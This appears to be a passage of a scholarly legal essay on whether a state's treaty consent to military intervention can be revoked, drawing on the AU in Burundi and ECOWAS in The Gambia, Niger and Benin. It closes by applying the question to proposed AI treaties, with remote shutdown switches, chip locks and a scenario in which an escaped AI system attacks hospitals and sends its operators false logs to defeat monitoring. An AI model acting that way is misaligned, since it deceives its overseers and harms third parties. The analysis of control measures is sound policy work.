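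None of this is a clear admission that the Union needs permission. The roadmap is not binding, and an organization may ask for authorization because it wants money and political cover. Svicevic points out that the Union's peace operations depend heavily on outside funding. The roadmap also leaves open whether the "enforcement actions" it mentions include operations under Article 4(h).

Still, troops sent to fight a functioning government that has refused them are probably taking enforcement action, even if an earlier government consented by treaty. If so, the government's objection matters even on Buchan and Tsagourias's account of consent. It may not revoke the consent given in the Act, but the Union can no longer rely on that consent alone and has to persuade the Security Council to authorize the operation. The case for calling the operation consensual is much stronger where the government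 has collapsed and nobody objects.

### Burundi refuses a force

The Union has come close to using Article 4(h) once. In 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, decided to run for a disputed third term. According to UN News (2015), the violence that followed had killed at least 400 people and driven 220,000 into neighbouring countries by December. Attacks on military barracks in the capital that month reportedly left 87 dead.

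In November the Peace and Security Council had asked Burundi to cooperate with a larger team of human rights observers and military experts. In the communiqué, the African Union recalled that members had promised, in the protocol that set up the Council, to accept and implement its decisions. The organization itself was appealing to *pacta sunt servanda*, though the appeal concerned observers and not a force that might have to fight.

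On 17 December the Peace and Security Council authorized the African Prevention and Protection Mission in Burundi, known by its French acronym, MAPROBU. The African Union communiqué set an initial term of six months and listed preventing any deterioration in security as the mission's first task. *African Union Sending Peacekeepers to Burundi* (Joseph, 2015) reported that the force would have up to 5,000 soldiers and police and that Burundi had four days to accept it. The Peace and Security Council threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused. According to The EastAfrican's *AU proposes 5,000 peacekeepers for Burundi* (2015), a diplomat who attended the meeting told reporters that the rule allowed deployment without the consent of Burundi's leader.

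Accounts differ on whether this decision used the clause. The Institute for Security Studies' *Highlights of PSC decisions in December 2015* describes it as made under Article 4(h), and Dersso's *AU Decision Making on Burundi* (2024) calls it the first time the Union expressly relied on the article. But under the Act only the Assembly can decide to intervene, and it had not voted. The decision is more accurately called a threat to intervene, since the government still had a chance to agree.

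Svicevic writes that the Union also appealed to the UN Security Council for authorization. The UN Secretary-General forwarded the communiqué to the Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2015). By then the Council had noted the planned mission and, according to UN News, called on all Burundian parties to cooperate fully. This gave the mission political support but did not authorize anyone to fight Burundi's army.

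Burundi maintained that it needed no peacekeepers. When the Peace and Security Council met again at the end of January 2016, this time as heads of state, Burundi's delegation said its government rejected the force. In their communiqué, the leaders noted the refusal and said that MAPROBU would not deploy because it was "premature" to send it. They chose instead to support talks under Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, and to send a high-level delegation.

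Outside accounts put more weight on the refusal. ReliefWeb's *The PSC in search of credibility and balance in dealing with Burundi* reports that the heads of state rejected deployment without the government's consent. Egmont Institute's *Missing the target* likewise says they shelved the plan and called for Burundi's approval. The Government of Burundi (2016) welcomed the decision not to send troops "without the request or consent of the Burundian people". Its objection alone had been enough to keep the troops out, although it had not left the Union or given notice that it would.

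### Did the leaders think the law required consent?

De Wet, who thinks that general international law requires fresh consent, can cite the episode as support, because the Peace and Security Council asked for Burundi's agreement before sending anyone and the heads of state gave up the plan when they did not get it. Svicevic concludes more cautiously that the request for consent, together with the appeal to the Security Council, suggests that the Union may not yet be willing to rely on Article 4(h) purely as advance consent.

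The four-day deadline is hard to reconcile with de Wet's argument. An organization that believed it needed fresh consent would have had no reason to threaten to go in without it. In December, at least, the Peace and Security Council was prepared to claim publicly that Burundi's refusal would not prevent a deployment. The retreat in January carries more weight because it came from heads of state, but the reason they gave was that the deployment was "premature". A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and an objection to timing is weak evidence that they believed the law required Burundi's consent. It even suggests that they might have sent the force later.

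The leaders may have retreated because they doubted whether the crimes in Article 4(h) had occurred. The force authorised in December had a preventive mandate, and Crisis Group's *Statement on the AU Authorisation of a Peace Mission to Burundi* (2015) welcomed it as a way to halt a slide towards civil war and mass atrocities. The Act allows intervention "in respect of" the three crimes, which does not clearly cover crimes that have not yet begun. The Pretoria experts thought it was enough for people to be at risk of these crimes, but their principles are not binding.

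This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hundreds of people had already died, and crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians but no particular number of deaths. Perez-Leon-Acevedo wrote in 2016 that one could argue for applying the clause more urgently in Burundi than in Darfur or Libya. The word "premature" is also at least as consistent with wanting to give the talks more time as with doubting the crimes.

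In Darfur, it was much less doubtful that the threshold for intervention had been met. In 2005 a UN commission found that Sudan's government and its allied militias were responsible for serious violations amounting to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Union still did not invoke Article 4(h), and its peacekeepers operated with Sudan's agreement. Uncertainty about the facts therefore cannot fully explain the Union's caution.

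Political motives probably explain more. Amvane asked in 2015 which African leader would use the clause against a colleague, given that many had weak democratic credentials themselves. Sending 5,000 troops against the wishes of Burundi's government would also have required money and countries willing to let their soldiers fight its army. Leaders with these worries would have acted the same way whether or not they thought Burundi had a legal right to refuse.

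The Burundi case is therefore decent evidence that the Union is unwilling to override a functioning government, but only weak evidence that it believes it legally cannot. The case fits Raube's view slightly better than de Wet's, because Burundi expressly refused the force. Nobody had to decide whether the Union could have sent it if the government had not responded within the four days.

### Since 2016

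The Union does not seem to have invoked Article 4(h) since. Svicevic's article treats Burundi as the only invocation in the Union's first two decades, and Afronomicslaw wrote in August 2022 that the Union had yet to act on the clause.

The war that broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces is the most obvious case since then. In June 2026 the African Union was still responding with statements and mediation. On 22 June the chairperson of its Commission issued a statement on the escalating violence and received a briefing from the Union's envoy to Sudan on the peace efforts. There is no sign that the Assembly has voted to intervene.

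## ECOWAS, the Niger coup and whose objection counts

ECOWAS has been much more willing than the African Union to send troops into its member states. It did so in The Gambia in 2017 and in Benin in 2025, and in 2023 it threatened to invade Niger. In all three countries, more than one person or group claimed to be in charge. One therefore has to decide whose objection counts as the state's before asking whether that objection defeats the state's advance consent.

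### What the 1999 Protocol permits

Article 25 of ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping* lists six triggers:

- aggression or conflict in a member state, or the threat of it
- conflict between member states
- internal conflict that threatens to cause a humanitarian disaster or seriously threatens peace in the region
- serious and massive violations of human rights and the rule of law
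- the overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government
- any other situation that the Mediation and Security Council decides on

When a trigger occurs, the Council can choose from several responses under Article 27, including mediation by respected elders, a fact-finding mission and military force. Article 10 gives it the power to authorize all forms of intervention, and under the voting rule in Article 9, four states could be enough to do so.

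No article of the Protocol explicitly allows troops to enter a country whose government refuses them. But Hartmann and Striebinger (2015) read it as allowing a majority to order intervention against the target's will, which they think only the UN Security Council could do before. Article 35 supports this reading because it commits members to cooperate with the regional force and especially to let it move freely within their territories. However, Article 38 requires ECOWAS to arrange troop transport "in consultation with the host country", which seems to imply a willing host. Hartmann and Striebinger's reading fits the list of triggers better, though the consent is less explicit than in the African Union's Article 4(h), which refers to a right to intervene.

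Article 52 requires ECOWAS to inform the United Nations of any military intervention, "in accordance with Chapters VII and VIII" of the UN Charter. In *The evolving role of ECOWAS and the SADC in peace-operations*, De Wet thinks the word "inform" suggests that ECOWAS expected to intervene without prior authorization. Buchan and Tsagourias agree, and read Article 52 as confirming that ECOWAS needs none. Corten concludes from the same sentence that ECOWAS does need authorization, because Chapter VIII includes the authorization rule in Article 53.

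The Protocol's wording is probably weak evidence either way. Article 54 of the UN Charter already requires regional organizations to keep the Security Council informed, in addition to the need for authorization, and the Protocol's drafters may simply have repeated that duty.

### The Gambia in January 2017

In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since 1994, lost a presidential election to Adama Barrow by 208,487 votes to 227,708. He conceded, then rejected the result a week later and deployed troops in the capital. On 17 December ECOWAS leaders said they would "take all necessary measures to strictly enforce the results". Six days later the head of the ECOWAS Commission named Senegal to lead a military operation and put standby forces on alert.

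Barrow took the oath of office on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal. The Security Council adopted Resolution 2337 that day, and ECOWAS troops entered The Gambia. Niyo puts their number at 7,000 and notes that ECOWAS soon paused the advance. Jammeh gave up power on 21 January.

In Resolution 2337, the Security Council gave "full support" to ECOWAS's commitment to secure respect for the election result "by political means first". Svicevic (2018), in *Military intervention in the Gambia*, observes that "first" suggests force might follow, and thinks one can plausibly argue that the Council implicitly authorized it. But the Council did not act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which it normally uses to authorize force, and several members rejected this reading when they voted. According to *How Africa Shapes International Law*, Uruguay's representative insisted that Article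 53 requires "express, affirmative and prior" authorization, and Bolivia's denied that the resolution endorsed force. Those statements make it hard to defend the claim that the Council implicitly authorized force.

Senegal had good reasons to justify the operation by Barrow's appeal rather than the Protocol. The coup trigger fitted badly because Jammeh was a sitting president who refused to leave, and nobody had overthrown an elected government in the ordinary sense. Konchak points to the trigger for serious violations of the rule of law, but Jammeh's supporters could have disputed whether one man's refusal to accept an election was serious and massive enough. Relying on the Protocol alone would also have started an argument about Article 53 with members of the Council who had just stressed it. A request from a president whom the Council recognized avoided both problems.

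According to Svicevic, the ECOWAS troops waited at the border until Barrow had asked for them. ECOWAS evidently wanted fresh consent, though perhaps only for political protection.

ECOWAS's December threats are slightly better evidence for a treaty right, because they came a month before Barrow took office. Even a threat needed some legal basis, and the Protocol was one candidate. However, ECOWAS had asked the United Nations to endorse its decisions, and Corten recalls that ECOWAS favoured Security Council authorization. It may have been threatening an operation that it expected the Council to approve.

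Jammeh still controlled the army and the territory when the troops arrived, yet very few governments treated his resistance as The Gambia's refusal, so control alone did not determine who could object for the state. But the case does not show that a treaty overrides an objection, because the man the Council regarded as president had invited the troops.

### Niger in 2023

On the morning of 26 July 2023, soldiers under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of the presidential guard, stopped President Mohamed Bazoum from leaving his residence in Niamey. France had about 1,500 soldiers in the country. Corten cites reports that Niger's foreign minister and the commander of its national guard asked France to intervene that morning, and that Bazoum opposed it because he preferred to negotiate. Around midnight, ten officers announced on television that his government was over. Two days later Tchiani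 proclaimed himself president.

On 30 July ECOWAS gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum or face measures that could include force. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, replied that they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war on themselves. The deadline passed on 6 August. On 10 August ECOWAS ordered the deployment of its standby force, but its chairman, President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria, said it would exhaust diplomacy first.

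ECOWAS did not specify the legal basis for an intervention, but Konchak finds strong hints that it had the treaty in mind. ECOWAS described its mobilization order as activating a clause on "the application of legitimate force", and said the decision was backed by Community law to which every member, including Niger, had subscribed.

These hints point to ECOWAS's own law, but not clearly to the 1999 Protocol, which does not contain the phrase "legitimate force". The phrase appears in a 2012 ECOWAS act, which Corten quotes, on sanctions against members that break their obligations. ECOWAS had also used the phrase over Côte d'Ivoire, before that act existed. If ECOWAS had thought the Protocol's coup clause was enough, it could easily have cited Article 25(e), as it did two years later in Benin.

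The junta's position was much clearer. It called the threats aggression, named its own government on 10 August and said it would prosecute Bazoum for treason. Niger had therefore objected, if Tchiani's regime could speak for the state.

Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that Bazoum's newspaper appeal of 3 August may have implicitly invited force without mentioning it. They compare his words with Barrow's equally general appeal in 2017. The comparison has some merit, since ECOWAS had already threatened force when Bazoum wrote, and readers could guess what kind of help it was offering.

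Bazoum's other conduct suggests otherwise, though. He reportedly opposed French help on the first day, and in September he asked the ECOWAS Court of Justice to order Niger to restore constitutional order immediately. Corten infers that Bazoum preferred diplomacy, which seems right, but he was under house arrest, and it is difficult to know what he would have asked for if he had been free to speak.

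The intervention never happened, for many political reasons. *A Shift Of The Collective Security Architecture In West Africa* reports that tens of thousands of coup supporters rallied in Niamey as the deadline approached, and that the junta sought help from the Russian mercenary company Wagner. An American envoy, Victoria Nuland, held talks with the coup leaders on 7 August, and a week later Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, stressed the need for a peaceful resolution. ECOWAS members disagreed about using force. In September, Niger formed its defence alliance with Mali and Burkina Faso, so an invasion risked a war with three states.

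Some governments also had legal doubts. Corten lists Algeria, Russia and two ECOWAS members, Guinea and Cape Verde, among the states that questioned the plan. But nothing suggests that ECOWAS held back because it thought the junta's objection had cancelled Niger's consent. Its retreat, like the African Union's in Burundi, is therefore weak evidence on whether a later objection has that legal effect.

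### Who could speak for Niger?

The traditional test of effective control favours the junta, which held the capital, the army and most state institutions. Corten also notes that the African Union suspended the state itself on 22 August and that ECOWAS sanctioned it, which would be odd if the coup leaders represented only themselves. By October, the junta's appointee was representing Niger at the United Nations. Corten concludes that the regime, however illegitimate, had the power to accept a military operation, and so presumably to refuse one.

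A test based on recognition favours Bazoum, at least at first. On 28 July the Security Council called his administration the "legitimate government" in a press statement. Writing in Just Security, Raube reports that scholars widely agree that a recognized incumbent keeps the right to invite troops even when its control has become "fictitious". She adds that the same test applies to revoking an invitation. On that approach, the junta cannot refuse foreign troops on Niger's behalf until it gains the power to invite them.

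Buchan and Tsagourias put more weight on democratic legitimacy, meaning how a government gained power. In August 2023 this test gave the same answer as recognition, but the two can give different answers over time, because other governments may gradually start dealing with a junta, which would not change the fact that Bazoum was elected.

Past practice does not clearly favour one test. In 1997 Sierra Leone's deposed president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, asked for help from exile in Guinea. Nigerian forces operating under ECOWAS restored him the next year, and the Security Council praised ECOWAS's role. But Nigeria also claimed self-defence, because the new regime had attacked Nigerian troops already in the country. When Haiti's deposed president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, appealed for intervention, the United States obtained the Council's authorization before acting. In 2014 Russia relied on a request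 from Ukraine's ousted president, Viktor Yanukovych, and most states that reacted condemned the operation.

According to Corten, the interventions in Yemen and The Gambia were accepted because the Security Council had clearly confirmed the inviting leader's authority. Requiring outside confirmation is a sensible way to limit abuse. If legitimacy alone were enough, a powerful neighbour could declare a fallen ally the real president and intervene at his request, much as Russia did. Soldiers who seized power could cancel their country's treaty consent the same day if the test were control alone. The requirement prevents both, but it gives the Council's permanent members another veto.

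For Niger, the Council had issued a press statement but no resolution, and Corten doubts that this was enough. The statement is still good evidence of whom the Council regarded as the government two days after the coup, but not of who represented Niger in October.

The table applies the three views to each answer. It assumes that ECOWAS had taken the necessary vote, and it leaves Article 53 aside.

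| Effect of the consent in the Protocol | If the junta spoke for Niger | If Bazoum spoke for Niger |
|---|---|---|
| It binds until the treaty ends | Lawful; the junta's objection has no effect | Lawful, even if Bazoum had objected |
| It holds unless revoked | Unlawful once the junta objected | Lawful, because Bazoum had not revoked it |
| It never suffices without fresh consent | Unlawful, because the junta refused | Unlawful unless Bazoum specifically asked for force |

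The identity of the government decides the outcome on Raube's view, but makes no difference on the view that consent binds until the treaty ends. If Bazoum had smuggled out a message asking ECOWAS to stay away because he feared a regional war, Buchan and Tsagourias's argument about the Protocol would still have let ECOWAS invade Niger to restore him, which is an awkward result. They accept that Bazoum's opinion would prevail if one of his officials requested intervention and he freely rejected it, but they say this about fresh consent, not consent already given in the Protocol.

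That seems a stronger objection to their view than any the junta could raise. The coup clause exists to protect elected governments, so it is hard to see why such a government should have no say in whether its neighbours start a war on its behalf.

### May a junta revoke consent given to stop juntas?

In September 2023 the international lawyer Omar Hammady assessed ECOWAS's plan on the blog *EJIL: Talk!*. Buchan and Tsagourias cite him for the argument that the new regime's opposition withdrew Niger's consent. Niyo lists him among those who think advance consent needs confirmation at the time of the intervention. The withdrawal argument does not depend on that requirement.

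Buchan and Tsagourias dismiss the junta's statement as a "political gimmick", but Niyo accepts that if the junta was the de facto government, its opposition could signal a revocation of consent. He therefore wants a temporary restriction on the power to revoke.

In a 2001 protocol, ECOWAS members declared "zero tolerance" for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means and placed their armed forces under civilian authority. The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would make unconstitutional changes of government an international crime, but too few states have ratified it for it to enter into force. A junta that objects to the intervention clause is therefore trying to benefit from conduct that its own state has promised not to tolerate.

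But even if a state breaks these promises, its government can still speak for it. The Malabo Protocol would give sitting heads of state immunity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a coup leader never acquires the office. The 1999 Protocol also does not bar a government that took power by force from objecting. Its drafters listed coups as a trigger for intervention, so they could easily have addressed the objection that any coup leader would make.

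Raube, writing in Just Security, offers a better argument for a restriction, though without endorsing it. Denying a regime any authority to invite or refuse troops intrudes heavily on sovereignty, and holding it to one specific consent that an earlier government gave intrudes less. This narrower restriction would acknowledge that the junta governs Niger. The junta could still represent the country at the United Nations, sign contracts and invite allies, but it could not cancel the clause on coups.

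The weakness of this argument is that a specific earlier consent binds every successor government, not only a junta. If that is enough reason to ignore a junta's objection, it is not obvious why an elected successor should be able to revoke the clause. The difference has to come from how the junta took power, which again raises the question of democratic legitimacy, a disputed test.

Judging by the dates, a special bar on revoking consent would have mattered less in Niger than it first appears. When ECOWAS ordered its force to deploy on 10 August, the coup was fifteen days old and the Security Council had recently called Bazoum's government the legitimate one. Under the recognition test, the junta's objection probably did not yet count as Niger's, so there was no valid objection for the bar to restrict. By October the junta held Niger's UN seat, and the argument for ignoring its objection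 was much weaker. The bar would have made a difference only from the time the junta became the government until the bar expired.

Niyo's proposal is therefore best read as a suggestion for changing or developing the law. He himself concludes that the legality of ECOWAS interventions remains uncertain without Security Council authorization or fresh consent from a government in effective control. If ECOWAS's members want a junta's objection to have no effect, they could amend the Protocol to say so and specify for how long. That would at least remove doubt about what they had agreed.

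### Benin: a request and the clause together

On 7 December 2025, soldiers appeared on Benin's state television and falsely declared that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Obasi writes in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that Talon's government asked for assistance and that Tinubu ordered Nigeria's air force to strike positions linked to the plotters. Nigeria also sent troops to Cotonou, Benin's main city, under the auspices of ECOWAS. Within hours, the government announced that the coup had failed.

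This time ECOWAS cited the clause explicitly. In the *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025), its Commission announced that the chair of the heads of state had ordered the standby force to deploy under, in particular, Article 25(e) of the 1999 Protocol. Troops from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana were to support Benin's government and army. The Commission did not mention a request.

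Tinubu said both that Nigeria's air force had operated at Benin's request and that the forces had acted under the ECOWAS mandate, according to 21st Century Chronicle's *ECOWAS deploy troops to Benin after foiled coup* (2025). Talon was in command and told the country that the situation was "totally under control", as DW's *Benin* (2025) reported. There is no sign that he objected to the regional force, whose mandate was to help him.

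The request was probably the operation's legal basis under general international law, while the Protocol gave ECOWAS its internal authority to deploy a force. The request also mattered under the UN Charter because a deployment that a threatened government asks for may never need the Security Council's authorization, as UP College of Law's *Reading Article 53 Against the Practice It No Longer Describes* notes.

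If ECOWAS had relied on the Protocol alone, its procedure would have been open to question. The Commission referred to "consultation" among members of the Mediation and Security Council, not to a two-thirds vote. Article 27 allows the Executive Secretary, in consultation with the chairman, to take "all necessary and urgent measures", but it is unclear whether these include sending an army. Talon's request made the procedural problem much less serious.

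Benin is the clearest example of ECOWAS invoking its coup clause, but it does not test whether a state can later object. Like the 2008 Comoros operation, the intervention was lawful on all three views as long as the government had asked for it. It does show that the clause can be useful even when nobody's objection is overridden, because ECOWAS was able to respond on the day of the coup attempt.

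### What support and silence can prove

Konchak relies heavily on how other states reacted to the threat against Niger. France said it supported ECOWAS's efforts to defeat the coup "with firmness and determination", and the United States backed a return to democratic rule. Eleven ECOWAS members committed to supporting an intervention. On 11 August the chairperson of the African Union Commission expressed strong support for ECOWAS's decisions. Konchak thinks these reactions carry special weight because France, the United States and the African Union had particular interests at stake.

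Most of these statements were too general to establish a treaty right. A government can support ECOWAS's "efforts" because it hopes a threat will make negotiations succeed. France also refused to deal with the junta and still regarded Bazoum as president, so it could have thought he was entitled to invite the troops. The African Union's Peace and Security Council later welcomed ECOWAS's efforts to find a peaceful solution, but this did not endorse force. The UN Security Council's statement of support came two days before the ultimatum.

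*How Africa Shapes International Law* treats other states' silence as acceptance because they knew about ECOWAS's interventions, had decades to respond and had an interest in the rules on force. But silence can amount to acceptance only if states know which legal claim they are expected to answer. In Liberia, Sierra Leone and The Gambia, ECOWAS or its members could point to a request from a president. De Wet found in her earlier study that all the West and Southern African operations she examined were based on the recognized government's consent. States that kept quiet may therefore have accepted that a president can invite troops after losing control. They did not have to consider whether a treaty could replace the invitation.

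Opposition to the Niger plan was also based more on law than Konchak allows. In a letter to the United Nations on 8 August, which Corten quotes, Mali and Burkina Faso accused ECOWAS of breaking completely with international legality by choosing coercion, including armed force, against a sovereign country. Konchak discounts their protests partly because neither state expressly denied ECOWAS's authority under the 1999 Protocol. Both military governments had an obvious interest in discouraging interventions against juntas, but a self-interested protest can still be a legal one, and ECOWAS members that feared coups at home had interests too.

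The support of the eleven members is probably the most useful evidence. Under the Vienna Convention, how parties apply a treaty can help establish what it means, so their support strengthens the reading that Article 25 covers force against a junta. But that evidence is incomplete, because other parties disagreed. Agreement among West African states about what their Protocol means also could not settle whether the UN Charter lets them enforce it against a member that refuses.

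## What this means for treaties on AI emergencies

Suppose that an AI system in a data centre has escaped its operators' control and is harming people in other countries. A treaty lets the other parties disable the data centre, but the host state objects just before they do. No such treaty is in force, though several groups have proposed agreements that would raise this problem. The lawyers who debate intervention clauses do not seem to have applied their arguments to AI, and the main AI proposal does not discuss the clauses on Cyprus or Africa, so applying those arguments to an AI treaty is an extrapolation.

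### What the proposals authorize

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban the largest AI training runs, require monitoring of AI chip clusters and restrict some research. The United States and China would form its first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus.

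Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", allows any party to act against a state or anyone else if there is credible evidence that they are building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the rules, or are about to. That party may sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over.

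Article XII avoids the main defect of the Treaty of Guarantee because it clearly covers the use of force. But as in Cyprus, each state decides for itself whether the conditions for using force are met. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and since it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The earlier version of Article XII from *If Anyone Builds It* at least required the Council to report to a conference of all the parties.

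Oddly, the draft makes an inspection harder to start than a military strike. Inspectors can visit a suspected site only if the whole Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory, while a strike needs no prior vote.

The draft also fits the data centre example poorly. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A weaker system that had escaped its operators and was attacking hospitals would not meet that definition, even if nobody could control it. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover an illegally trained system but not a permitted one that went wrong.

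The draft bases Protective Actions on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. MIRI's later *Summary* (2026) says the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out such operations, but also describes Article XII as authorizing them. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the parties as a defensive military coalition. Article XII also applies to states that never joined, so the target's consent cannot be its general legal basis.

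If self-defence justifies the operation, the host's objection is irrelevant, because a state defending itself does not need its attacker's permission. But Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack, but training a dangerous system is not an attack, and an accident in a private data centre is not obviously an attack by the host state. The parties' treaty could not widen Article 51, because the Charter prevails over it. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes carry out such operations, but do not establish that the operations were lawful.

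Consent might still serve as a second legal basis among the parties. Under Article XII, they promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as provocative, and agree that it is neither aggression nor a justification for force. One could read this as advance consent to a strike on their own data centres, but a promise not to retaliate is different from permission to enter, and consent to force must be clearly established. An objecting government could argue, much as Cyprus did, that it never consented to the use of force.

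Other proposals largely avoid the question. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's summary, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would pause AI development once AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. If each government is responsible for carrying out the pause at home, other states would need to intervene only if one refused. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. McKay's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* describes the threat as including cyber and even physical attacks. This strategy does not depend on the target's consent, so the target has no consent to revoke.

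### Which measures count as force?

An air strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. So is a cyber operation that makes the centre's equipment burn out, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), because physical damage counts whatever weapon causes it. An operation that stops the computers without breaking anything is harder to classify. Buchan, who also co-wrote the main defence of binding treaty consent, reports that a growing number of states would call this force if its effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack. He thinks this makes sense because states now depend so heavily on computer networks.

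The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, on sabotaging a rival's AI, concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the threshold for a use of force. It adds that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has officially called it one. A UN working group negotiated rules for cyberspace for five years, but The National (2026) reports that, after some participants objected, the group dropped a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force. More than 100 states have published their own views on how international law applies to cyberspace.

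The table gives a rough classification of what an AI treaty might allow.

| Measure | How it works | Is it force? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Experts visit the site with the host's cooperation | No |
| Cutting off services | Foreign companies stop supplying computing, software or licences | No |
| Agreed remote shutdown | The parties use a switch that the host accepted in the treaty | Probably not, if it is temporary and causes no serious harm |
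| Hacking the system | The parties break into the data centre's computers | Disputed; it depends on the effects |
| Destruction or armed seizure | Troops, aircraft or a destructive cyber operation disable the site | Yes |

Governments may be able to cut off services without any new treaty. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that the companies operating them are not always based in the host country. An operator's home state can claim jurisdiction over the company, which gives it a legal "hook" into a data centre abroad. Whether this gives it actual control depends on existing agreements, the company's cooperation and the state's power to enforce its orders. The home state could order the company to cut off services without entering the host's territory, though the host might resent the order. In its 1986 *Nicaragua*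 judgment, the International Court of Justice did not regard American cuts in aid and trade as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention.

A remote shutdown is more intrusive. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow chips to contain a mechanism that lets the Executive Council disable them if it cannot verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also mention two stronger options that they left out. The United States and China could install switches that could permanently shut off each other's chips, or chips could carry locks that let them keep working only with regular approval from several countries.

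The locks look legally safer than a switch that permanently ruins the chips, which is much closer to bombing them. With a lock, the chips stop working if the other countries withhold approval, and nobody has to send a destructive command into the host's territory. Both ideas depend on technology that may not be reliable yet, because Scher and colleagues expect that owners could currently bypass remote monitoring. Still, there is interest in building such tools. In September 2026, Scribner reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that President Trump had hinted at the technology by saying that "we always have something to stop them".

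### Why force makes the difference

Most of the arguments for letting a state revoke its consent concern force. Raube's and Corten's both depend on the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, so neither applies to an inspection or to a temporary shutdown that falls below the threshold of force. Gaja's doubts about standing permission also concerned force. If a measure does not breach Article 2(4), the host cannot cite a conflict with that article as grounds for disregarding the treaty under Article 103 of the Charter. A regional organization would probably not need the Security Council's authorization for such a measure either, since in practice economic sanctions do not require it.

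The practical worry about abuse also becomes less serious, because the host can restart a data centre that others shut down by mistake, whereas nobody can undo the bombing of the wrong building. But a shutdown that cuts off a hospital's records could kill people before anyone reverses it, and it would then probably be a use of force under Buchan's test.

A host that accepted remote shutdown in a treaty could still invoke its sovereignty and the rule against coercive intervention, but its objection would not withdraw the permission unless the treaty allowed this or the host had another valid ground under the law of treaties. States regularly limit these protections by treaty, and the *Wimbledon* judgment against Germany, which was in a similar position, is a good precedent.

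### The example of challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows how far states will go in accepting measures that do not involve force. Any party that suspects a breach can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. It may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention, for example by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must still let them establish the relevant facts.

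The other members can stop the inspection if the request is abusive. According to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the inspected state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority of all its members. Its discussions may not delay the preparations, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state votes.

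The draft AI treaty borrows the idea but allows an inspection only if the Executive Council approves it by consensus. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. The Convention's rule suits an emergency better because a divided council cannot block an inspection by failing to decide. In the AI treaty, it would also prevent the United States or China from vetoing an inspection of its own data centres.

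The Convention does not let inspectors use force to enter a site. If a state refuses them entry, it breaks the treaty, and the other members can respond with sanctions or take the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Advance consent to inspection can therefore be fully binding without authorizing anyone to enforce it militarily. Dinstein drew much the same distinction for military intervention.

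No challenge inspection appears ever to have taken place, so this model is untested. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The OPCW, which administers the Convention, cannot order one itself. Its Director-General told members in October 2025 that its staff cannot start any investigation on their own initiative (OPCW, 2025). According to a July 2025 OPCW note, a review conference had asked the staff to be better prepared to carry out a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

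Governments probably hesitate to request inspections because finding nothing would embarrass them, and because the accused state might respond with a request of its own. An AI treaty could have the same problem. If a technical body could also request inspections, they would depend less on one government's willingness to accuse another.

### One clause under the three views

Suppose a treaty provides that if an expert panel confirms that an AI system in one party's territory is beyond its operators' control and is seriously harming other states, the other parties may shut it down remotely. If that fails, they may use force limited to the data centre.

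*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the United States, describes a realistic scenario. A mid-sized firm adapts a leading AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Suppose the hardware is in a data centre in a small country, most of the victims are abroad, and the panel has confirmed the facts. Nobody has the Security Council's authorization or a valid claim of self-defence.

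| Effect of advance consent | Measure | The host agrees | It stays silent | It objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It binds until the treaty ends | Remote shutdown | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
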